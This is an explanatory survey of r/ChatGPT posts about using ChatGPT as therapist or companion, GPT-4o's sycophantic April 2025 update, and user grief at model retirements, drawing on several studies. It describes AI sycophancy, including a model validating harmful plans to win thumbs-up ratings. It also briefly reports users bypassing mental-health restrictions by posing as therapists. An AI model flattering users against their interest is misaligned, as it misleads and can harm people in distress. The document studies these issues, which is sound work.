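# Emotional attachment, companionship and mental-health threads on r/ChatGPT

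## r/ChatGPT, GPT-4o and sycophancy

r/ChatGPT is a public discussion forum about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. It is one of more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, on the website Reddit, and it opened the day after the chatbot did. Much of its traffic is ordinary: questions about features, complaints about faults, jokes. But people also use it to describe ChatGPT as a therapist or companion, to mourn versions that OpenAI has changed or withdrawn, and to report that a partner or relative has become deluded while using it. Many of these posts concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and that many users grew attached to. Many also bear on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

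### The forum and the people who post there

OpenAI does not run r/ChatGPT but pays attention to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has answered members' questions there, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hits subreddit with copyright claim for using ChapGPT logo*. So some posts are partly petitions that their writers hope someone at OpenAI will read.

The forum's exact size is uncertain. Tom's Hardware gave it 5.4 million members, and a later directory listing, The Hive Index's *12 Online Communities for GPT*, gives 11.8 million. Both figures are poor measures of activity. Social Media Today reported that Reddit has since replaced public member counts with weekly visitors and contributions, partly because people can usually post without joining.

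Readers vote anonymously, and their votes decide which posts get seen. Reddit's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator for 2024, explains that every post starts with one upvote and needs further votes to become more visible. Someone who opens the forum therefore sees the posts that other readers found striking, funny or agreeable. These differ from the full range of posts people wrote, and their upvotes don't show whether the stories in them are true.

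Volunteer moderators enforce each subreddit's own rules. Under r/ChatGPT's rules as of about early 2025, users had to post in good faith and could not present misinformation as fact, but they did not have to substantiate personal stories. Moderators could remove a no-effort post unless it had already started an interesting discussion, which gave popular posts some protection. The rules also banned sexual content, which presumably kept some romantic material off the forum.

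*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the main dataset, which contains 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2025, an average of 125 posts a day. It excludes deleted or removed posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. It therefore misses personal disclosures that users later deleted or that nobody answered.

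Most of these people wrote very little. The median user posted once, five posts were enough to reach the top 2%, and only 32 users wrote more than 50. About half of each day's posts came from first-time posters. This is reassuring in one respect, because a small circle of enthusiasts could not have produced the patterns in the data. It also means that hardly anyone can be followed over time. If a user writes in March that ChatGPT has replaced her therapist, there is usually no post in September to say how that went. (A user here is an account. Reddit does not require people to disclose their identities, and some may open a second account for an intimate story.)

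Posters are not representative of ChatGPT's users either. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research that found Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. Posters are also a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users in April 2025, more than 5,000 for every person who posted in those three years.

### The model behind the name

ChatGPT is a product, and the model is the program inside it that writes the answers. OpenAI can change what a user is talking to without the user choosing it. It can retrain a model and put the new version out under the old name, as it did with five major updates to GPT-4o in that model's first year. It can edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. Or it can withdraw a model and move everyone to another. Four dates matter for the posts:

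- 13 May 2024: OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which becomes the default for most ChatGPT users.
- 24–25 April 2025: OpenAI updates GPT-4o and makes it noticeably more sycophantic. It begins to reverse the update on 28 April.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI launches GPT-5 and withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying subscribers after a protest.
- 13 February 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time.

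OpenAI gave different amounts of warning for the two retirements of GPT-4o. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted release notes dated 7 August, the day of the launch, and called the withdrawal a big surprise. For the second retirement, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The retired models stayed available to software developers through OpenAI's API, which is little use to people who only know the app.

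Forum readers therefore can't tell which model a post about "ChatGPT" refers to, or which version of 4o a post about "4o" refers to. Users who complain that their chatbot changed overnight may well be right, even when OpenAI has announced nothing.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

OpenAI's first statement on the April 2025 update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described sycophantic behaviour as "overly flattering or agreeable". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval, which it may do by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate it instead of improving its answers. OpenAI's second, longer statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also listed forms less obvious than praise: "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. These forms matter more than compliments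 for someone in distress.

Warmth is separate from sycophancy, since a model can be kind while telling someone that a plan is bad, or curt while agreeing with a falsehood. A post that praises GPT-4o for its warmth is therefore not necessarily a report of sycophancy.

The second statement also describes how OpenAI trains its models. The company takes a pre-trained base model and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers to prompts with a set of reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Each signal has a weight, and the weights together shape how the finished model behaves.

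An invented case shows how this can go wrong. A man writes that his sister forgot his birthday and that he means to cut her off, and he asks whether he is right. One possible answer acknowledges that he is hurt, points out that he has not asked her what happened, and suggests a phone call first. Another tells him that he is right, that he deserves people who value him, and that walking away takes courage. Suppose that OpenAI's primary signal, which stands for overall quality, favours the first answer, while users give the second more thumbs-up clicks. The total score is the weighted sum of the two signals:

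| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Endorses the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training pushes the model towards the answer that questions the plan at the first set of weights, and towards the other answer at the second. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once the thumbs signal carries more than three-eighths of the weight. Over many such adjustments, the model can pick up a general habit of endorsing what people bring to it, even though nobody has told it to flatter anyone and both signals measure something OpenAI has good reason to care about.

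Timing adds to the problem because the man clicks the thumbs-up button a few seconds after reading the reply, so his rating can't reflect any later damage to his relationship with his sister. OpenAI described a similar problem in its first statement about the April update, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

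### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. After two days of monitoring, the company could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late on 27 April it edited the system prompt as a quick fix. On 28 April it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its first public statement on 29 April and its second on 2 May.

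The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes. Its explanation is plausible, and it knows the training best, but it is explaining its own mistake.

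OpenAI's testing did not catch the sycophancy. The results on its standard sets of test questions generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to clear a model for release tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Research on emotional reliance was under way but not yet part of the release process. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results, and those users seemed to like it.

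That last result should have carried little weight. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company had also added users' clicks to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off but did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed that impression against the positive numbers and launched, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

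The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in general use for less than a week, so it cannot by itself explain months of posts that spring and summer. OpenAI then restored an earlier version, which it described as more balanced. The company did not claim to have removed sycophancy from that version, and it acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Complaints of flattery from June or July 2025 may therefore be accurate about the restored model.

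### What a post can be evidence of

A single post shows that someone has reported an experience, but it takes a large collection of dated posts to show how often people on the forum report it and whether that share is changing. Dai and colleagues, for example, found that therapy and companionship posts rose after May 2024.

The collection does not show how common the experience is among ChatGPT's users, because people post only what they think is worth posting. Dai and colleagues call this quality "postworthiness", and earlier research suggests that novelty and strong emotion drive much of it. Posts about programming became a smaller share of the forum over the three years, probably because programming with ChatGPT had become too routine to mention or the discussion had moved to specialised subreddits, rather than because people had stopped doing it. Similarly, a rise in posts about an experience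 may mean that more people are having it, or that more of those who have it feel able to write about it. Shame presumably keeps some experiences off the forum altogether.

Posts are even weaker evidence of cause. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claims, and their method gives a reason for caution. They fitted a trend line to each topic and let it bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. A bend at the GPT-4o release means that this date fit better than the other eleven, and a cause that arrived between releases could not show up on its own date. Releases also came close together. OpenAI rolled out ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o.

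A single screenshot is also poor evidence of a model's normal behaviour, because it can leave out earlier messages, remembered details and custom instructions, including an instruction to be adoring. Reporters who read the complaints of August 2025 thought that many looked partly or entirely AI-written, according to *ChatGPT users hate GPT-5’s “overworked secretary” energy, miss their GPT-4o buddy*. People may use a chatbot to put real grief into words, but the phrasing of such a post is poor evidence of how strongly the poster feels.

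How far a post can be relied on also depends on whether the writer is describing their own experience or someone else's. People writing about themselves know how the conversations felt, but it is harder for them to judge whether the conversations did them good, and someone who holds a false belief will not usually describe it as false. A wife or brother may notice a change that the person cannot see, but may never have read the chats, may not know what came before them, and may be writing in the middle of a quarrel. The person described has had no chance to answer. Most reports of delusion are second-hand accounts of this kind, including the 2025 thread "Chatgpt induced psychosis", whose title states a diagnosis and a cause that an anonymous post cannot establish.

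## Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist or companion

Posts about relying on ChatGPT emotionally include therapy posts, in which people describe using it for emotional support or for a mental-health problem, and companionship posts, in which they express attachment to it or treat it as a friend or partner. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the writer would feel that they had lost someone if they switched to another service that offered exactly the same help. The writer of a companionship post would, but the writer of a therapy post would lose little.

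### Hard cases and the size of the overlap

Some posts that seem to be about companionship are better counted as therapy. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who treated ChatGPT as an "interactive buddy" before bed, writing the day's worries in one long paragraph and asking for thoughts. Despite the word "buddy", I would count this as therapy because the user valued help with sorting out a muddle. I would also count the case of a user who gave ChatGPT the name, age and career of an invented psychotherapist, because the persona was a way to get a particular style of therapy.

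*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes the opposite case in its study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Users valued a named persona for emotional support, as they might a therapist, but one insisted that the persona could not exist on any other model. If a user will accept no replacement, the attachment is to the persona as a companion.

The labels apply to individual posts, so a user who vents every night to a persona she has named can write either kind. If she writes that the habit has eased her anxiety, that is a therapy post. If she writes that the persona sounded cold last night and she misses the old one, that is a companionship post. A post that says both gets both labels.

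Few r/ChatGPT posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist or companion cover both uses. Dai and colleagues found 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, including 364 about both. These 4,815 distinct posts make up about 3.5% of their dataset. The two subjects are still related, because only about 48 posts would be expected to cover both if they were independent. Of the more than 4,000 users who posted about either subject, only 446 posted about both.

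The two kinds also differ in what else their writers bring up. This table leaves out the posts that are both:

| Also in the post | All posts | Therapy only | Companionship only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal story of positive impact | 1.8% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Privacy concerns | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Naming ChatGPT | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| AI sentience | 1.8% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| A recent decline in quality | 3.0% | 1.0% | 6.6% |

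These differences make sense. A data leak could harm someone who has typed out a trauma history. People who value ChatGPT's personality will notice when OpenAI changes the model, and are more likely to wonder whether it is conscious.

The companionship label is broad, however, and the 2,926 people it covers are not all in love with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues illustrate the label with invented examples to avoid exposing posters, and one of these is only a complaint that a newer model is less fun to joke with than GPT-4o. Romantic relationships with AI form a separate topic, which made up 0.9% of posts in November 2025. The word "Bing" is also much more common in companionship posts than in therapy posts, so some of them are presumably about Microsoft's chatbot.

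### How the study found the topics

Dai and colleagues identified topics in the posts without a preset list. They used an OpenAI program to turn each post into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each list from at most four of 128 learned patterns, called features. Because of this limit, a feature tends to match a recognisable topic, such as login problems or therapy.

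GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, proposed a description of each feature by comparing posts that scored high on it with posts that did not. The researchers discarded 42 features that were too generic, too rare or off-topic, which left 86. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each post matched each description, and the majority of three answers decided the label. The researchers told it to answer "no" when uncertain, so the counts probably miss some ambiguous posts. The therapy topic also emerged when they grouped the posts in two other ways, so it does not depend on this particular network.

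They fitted each topic's trend line to its share of the day's posts, smoothed over 30 days:

share on day *t* = *b* + the sum over releases *j* of *c*ⱼ × max(0, *t* − *r*ⱼ)

Here *b* is the starting level, *r*ⱼ is the date of a release, and *c*ⱼ is how much the slope changes on that date. Each term is zero before its release. The procedure keeps only the slope changes that noticeably improve the fit. The researchers repeated it on 100 random resamples of the posts and called a slope change stable if it appeared in at least half of them.

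### The rise after May 2024

Therapy posts made up 0.7% of posts on the forum in January 2023 and 3.0% in November 2025. Companionship posts rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, then declined. At the forum's average of 125 posts a day, this is an increase from about one therapy post a day to about four, and from fewer than one companionship post a day to almost five at the peak.

Both lines turn upward on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The bend appeared in 79 of the 100 resamples for therapy and 63 for companionship, so the evidence for that date is stronger for therapy.

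Mental-health and emotional posts also made up a larger share of other topics. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive impact, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% after it, while the share about productivity did not change significantly. Among posts about daily or repeated use, the share with personal and emotional disclosures rose from 16% to 28.8%. Each comparison is within one broad topic, so a decline in posts about programming or homework can't fully explain these increases.

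I think the rise is real, but its link to GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, is less certain. The trend line could bend only on set dates, and the nearest others were 10 January, when the GPT Store launched, and 30 July, when Advanced Voice Mode made talking to ChatGPT aloud more natural. A change that began in April or June could therefore easily show up as a bend on 13 May. The memory feature, released two weeks before GPT-4o, is also a plausible cause, because a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce is more useful as a confidant.

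### Whether the forum gave an early warning

The change in trend in May 2024 is visible in hindsight. Dai and colleagues also designed a monitoring method, PuLSE, to find out when someone watching the forum day by day could have noticed the rise.

The method works like a gambler betting that a topic has grown. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each day's posts multiply it by

1 + *s* × (*x* − *m*)

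where *x* is the share of that day's posts in which the feature is active, *m* is a threshold set 5% above its past average, and *s* is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts as it goes. Days above the threshold make money and days below it lose money. If the topic has not really grown past the threshold, the gambler has no edge, and the chance of ever reaching 10 units is at most one in ten. So the method raises an alert at 10 units. Watching more features gives more chances of a false alarm, so the bar rises in proportion: 30 units each for three features, and 640 for 64.

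The researchers ran this on the old posts as if the posts were arriving live. The feature closest to therapy would have raised an alert on 20 October 2024 if it were the only feature watched, on 29 October if it were one of three, and in mid-December if it were one of 64. All three dates are before the sycophantic update of April 2025, which brought GPT-4o's behaviour to wide public attention.

They conclude that the information was available to anyone paying attention. But they picked the feature by hand, already knowing that therapy would matter. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, and they concede it is unclear whether anyone would have thought gratitude important. The mid-December date partly answers this objection, since it accounts for watching all 64 features rather than a chosen one, but someone would still have had to decide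 which alerts deserved attention.

The other problem is that the result depends heavily on when the features were learned. The method relearns them when they no longer describe new posts well. Features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, up to March 2023, never raised an alert about therapy, even when the test tracked only one feature. Among those learned in September 2023, the closest match was medical and psychological advice, which would have raised an alert on 19 December 2024 if tracked alone. The test gives the October dates only with features learned in April 2024. Even then, the feature that raised the alert was "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant", which covers both therapy and companionship.

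An alert also shows only that a topic has become more common, not whether the people posting are better or worse off.

OpenAI had already described the risk in August 2024 in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's capabilities and safety testing, with a short section on emotional reliance. During early testing, OpenAI had seen people use language that might indicate they were forming connections with the model. One example was "This is our last day together", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The company warned that a model that completes tasks and remembers key details could create over-reliance and dependence, and it promised further study.

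Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post article on AI therapy from 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. They also note that Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had been tracking this kind of use for "the past year or so". If so, OpenAI was tracking it by about the time of the system card, and had far better data than Reddit posts.

An alert in October 2024 would have given people outside OpenAI public evidence that emotional use was growing, five months before OpenAI published results from a trial on the subject. OpenAI had already considered the risk, so this is a more modest claim than "could have known", but it is a good argument for monitoring by outsiders.

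### What posters say helps and worries them

The trend lines show the number of posts, but not what people get from these conversations. Jung and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT for 118 words related to mental health, removed irrelevant results by hand, and closely analysed the remaining 177 posts and 9,924 comments. All date from ChatGPT's first year, before GPT-4o was released.

Availability was a large part of the appeal. Users wrote about long waiting lists, expensive sessions, unsupportive parents and friends who lived far away. ChatGPT answered at once and would discuss the same subject for as long as they wanted. Many also felt safer talking to a machine because it could not think less of them and they did not have to look after its feelings.

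The help they described was often practical. ChatGPT broke a complicated problem into steps, put a confused feeling into words or drafted a message to an estranged parent. Some people already in therapy used it to decide what to raise at the next session or to practise exercises at home. One therapist reported suggesting it to a severely depressed client who could not start his university thesis, and ChatGPT produced a list of first steps. Others asked it to imitate cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought. When ChatGPT began giving mental-health advice less readily, some got round the restrictions by posing as a therapist with a client or as a psychology student with homework.

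People often worried about the same qualities they praised. Users were grateful for validation, but some noticed that ChatGPT mirrored whatever they told it and could confirm a person's worst beliefs about themselves. People who had been in therapy said their most useful sessions had been uncomfortable. Users liked the privacy of not telling another human, but worried about what a company might do with the transcripts. They also feared that someone in distress would not recognise bad advice.

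The complaint about affirmation matters for the history of sycophancy because people were making it in 2023, well before GPT-4o and the April 2025 update. However, Jung and colleagues did not measure how common each view was, and people who tried ChatGPT once and found it useless had little reason to post.

A larger study looked at Reddit forums for mental-health conditions, including anxiety, trauma and ADHD, rather than forums about ChatGPT. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) searched 4.7 million posts from 47 of these forums and found 5,126 in which people described using AI for emotional support or therapy, or asked about it. People wrote about several chatbots, including ChatGPT.

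Posts there were more guarded, and 51% mentioned a risk or limitation, most often addiction and dependence. Only 1,280 posts compared AI with human therapy, of which 639 called AI worse, 478 complementary and 163 better. Companionship accounted for 9.4% of uses. It had a higher share of negative sentiment than emotional support and was the use most often associated with reports of dependence.

Aghakhani and Rezapour also used a framework from research on human therapy, which divides the relationship between therapist and client into agreement on tasks, agreement on goals, and an emotional bond. They measured how strongly each was associated with positive or negative sentiment towards the AI, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Tasks scored 0.93, goals 0.79 and the bond only 0.12. People who felt close to a chatbot were not much more likely to be positive about it.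 Those with a strong bond and negative feelings often wrote about being too attached.

The high scores for tasks and goals are somewhat suspect because language models assigned both the sentiment and the task labels from the same text, so a post that says "it helped me cope" almost automatically gets a positive label for both. The low score for the bond is more informative, because nothing in the labelling forced it to be low. It also supports the distinction between therapy and companionship with data from outside r/ChatGPT. But it can't establish that companionship causes dependence, since people who are already isolated may be more likely both to seek a companion and to become dependent on one.

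### A four-week randomised trial

To separate a chatbot's effects from differences between the people who choose to use it in different ways, researchers have to assign how each person uses it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They paid American adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI and the rest at the MIT Media Lab.

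The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each one to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or anything they liked. The combinations made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

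Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but less emotionally dependent, by 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Both differences shrank among people who used the chatbot longer each day. At average levels of use, voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage also shrank with heavier use. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones.

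These results don't fit the simple idea that talking to a chatbot about feelings makes people dependent on it. But the effects are tiny, and the loneliness result (p = 0.02) is weak evidence because the main analysis made sixteen such comparisons. The analysis also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which can distort a randomised comparison because the assigned groups affected that time. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.35. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final analysis, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

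The trial's best-known finding is that heavier daily users were lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. Usage time was not randomised, since participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also cannot establish whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every group had a chatbot. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

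The trial is also a better test of therapy-like use than of companionship. Fang and colleagues designed the personal condition to resemble a companion chatbot, but a daily prompt about gratitude seems closer to the guided reflection in therapy posts. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot, and the average participant spent just over five minutes a day on the task. Those who came to see ChatGPT as a friend reported more dependence and less contact with other people at the end, as the companionship posts might suggest. But the researchers could assign only the topic and voice, not whether someone saw ChatGPT as a friend, so the trial can't show that seeing it that way caused these outcomes.

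## Grief when a model is changed or withdrawn

When OpenAI changes or withdraws a model, users make three complaints in the same threads, and often in the same post. Some have lost a companion, a personality they knew and can't find in the new model. Some have lost a working tool, because the prompts and habits they built around the old model no longer give good results. Others object to having had no choice, whatever they think of the replacement. The distinction matters because a more capable model would satisfy someone who has lost a tool but wouldn't help someone who misses a particular personality.

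In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University tried to separate grief from resentment at losing a choice, using posts from X rather than Reddit. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts wrote over nine days of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13% described relying on the model for work and 27% expressed attachment to it, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Lai also looked for words such as "forced" and "imposed". About half of the posts that used them demanded some kind of right, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Grief and attachment were about equally common at every level of such language, at 13% to 17%. So people seem able to feel either grief or resentment without the other. The sample was small, though, and complaining of being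 "forced" is already close to claiming a right.

### The protest of August 2025

From 7 August 2025, each account lost eight older models, including GPT-4o, when it received GPT-5. ChatGPT also switched old conversations to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, according to release notes Willison quoted. Someone who reopened a months-long exchange with GPT-4o therefore found a different model answering. This may be why one student told Altman that GPT-5 seemed to be wearing a dead friend's skin.

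Users protested on r/ChatGPT and in a Reddit question session with OpenAI staff. Willison highlighted a comment from someone who used GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance", and pointed out that not everyone needs a model for coding. Around noon Pacific time on 8 August, Altman replied on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

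Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that Altman wrote on X that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. In the same post, he called suddenly withdrawing the old models a mistake, but he described those affected as users who depended on the models in their workflows, which is a complaint about losing a tool.

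### How many of the complaints were emotional

Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT from 7 to 14 August, almost five times the usual rate. Three of the four most common topics were complaints about GPT-5 (the other was pricing):

| Complaint | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with or hatred of a product version | 598 | 12.2% |
| Removal of GPT-4o and loss of control | 552 | 11.3% |
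| Lost, deleted or missing conversations | 370 | 7.6% |
| At least one of these | 1,332 | 27.2% |

Of the 1,332 complaints, 164 were also therapy or companionship posts. The researchers then looked for narrower themes among the complaints about GPT-4o's removal and about lost conversations. They found another 169 posts about companion-like relationships or the emotional limits on models, and 73 about grief, mourning or emotional loss. Together, the three groups total 406 posts, which is 30.5% of the complaints and 8.3% of all posts in that period.

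Dai and colleagues treat 30.5% as a minimum, but it may be too high, because someone can object to emotional limits on a model without being attached to it. A stricter count of 164 posts makes up 12.3% of the complaints. Judging by the trend lines, therapy and companionship posts together were about 6% or 7% of the forum in 2025, so even by the stricter count they were about twice as common among the complaints as in the forum overall.

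The researchers contrast the 30.5% with a much smaller figure from OpenAI's own data. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations and found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social-emotional issues. (Dai and colleagues also give this figure as 1.8% in one place.) The share depends partly on which uses are counted. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of usage in a broader category called "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play.

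The two results are compatible because one is a share of messages and the other is a share of complaints. Suppose a woman sends ChatGPT 98 messages a week about spreadsheets and two about her divorce, so only 2% of her messages are emotional. If GPT-5 is better at spreadsheets but seems cold about the divorce, her one Reddit post that week will be about the divorce. Neither figure measures how much she depends on the model, since those two messages might be the only time she discusses the divorce with anyone, or they might be an afterthought.

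Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much emotional use matters, or of how much users feel it matters. It is weak evidence of how many people were affected, because users who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to complain. But it is a good reason not to use the share of messages to predict how people will react when a model is withdrawn.

### Grief across languages and before and after an update

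The reaction also differed between languages. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X. Attachment was the main theme in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). English speakers posted more jokes, insults and criticism of how OpenAI runs its platform. Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about performance.

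Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing research that Japanese people tend to define themselves through relationships and Westerners through independence. The study did not test this explanation, and the Japanese and English posts may have come from different circles on X. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which raises the attachment count. His second coder was GPT-5, the model people were complaining about, though he settled their 27 disagreements himself.

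Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied a much larger sample, 54,861 posts from subreddits about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, as reported in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). They compared posts from the 30 days before and after an unpopular update to each product. The updates were the release of GPT-5 for ChatGPT and the removal of erotic roleplay from Replika in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Negative posts rose from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT and from 13% to 38% for Replika. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased. Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 15% for ChatGPT and 20% for Replika mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

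The timing makes the change in mood hard to dismiss as routine complaining, and the larger shift for Replika makes sense for an app that sells intimacy. But the negative posts about ChatGPT include all three complaints, so the measure doesn't separate anger about a worse tool from mourning. Paying users also had GPT-4o back for most of the 30 days after the update. The 15% and 20% are shares of posts about loss, so they don't measure the proportion of users in distress, and De Freitas notes that the study captured only people's language, without clinical assessments.

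Users' descriptions of the new models may also be inaccurate. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy, using 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and 2,100 scored responses. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini had statistically indistinguishable empathy scores (p = 0.115). The test is useful, but GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, and test scenarios lack the months of shared history that users may have with a model. A model can also score well on empathy and still sound wrong to someone used to the old one.

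### The retirement of 2026

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but users got 15 days. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Newer models now let users choose a friendly style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and OpenAI wanted to focus on the models most people used. It acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some users. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, until 3 April.

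The announcement gave no safety reason, but Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, argued that legal cases had forced OpenAI to retire the model to avoid further liability and moral backlash. Low usage and legal risk could both have contributed.

OpenAI's statement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day is hard to interpret, partly because the company did not say how many daily users it had. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, used an estimate of 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* used 800 million weekly users and got about 800,000. Free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option.

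The remaining users were persistent. During a live podcast with Altman in early February, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not discuss the retirement but said relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about". Some users tried to build their own versions of the model through OpenAI's API, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

### Whether the grief is a sign of harm

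Some people see the protests as proof of harmful dependence. On 8 August 2025, Altman said users who resisted GPT-5 wanted a "yes man", and he warned against unhealthy reliance on AI for psychological support. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* argued that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Karen Shen of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues found addictive patterns of chatbot use that affected people's daily lives, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). They think chatbots' design, including how easily they grant almost any request, could be part of the cause.

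Others see a real loss that deserves notice and sympathy. Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, argues that the tears showed the relationships had become part of people's lives, so ending them suddenly was disruptive, but were not necessarily a sign of either healthy or unhealthy attachment. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought healthy people might cope well but some users were losing a support system they relied on. De Freitas also says that attachment to an AI can bring benefits, such as a sense of security, while leaving people vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

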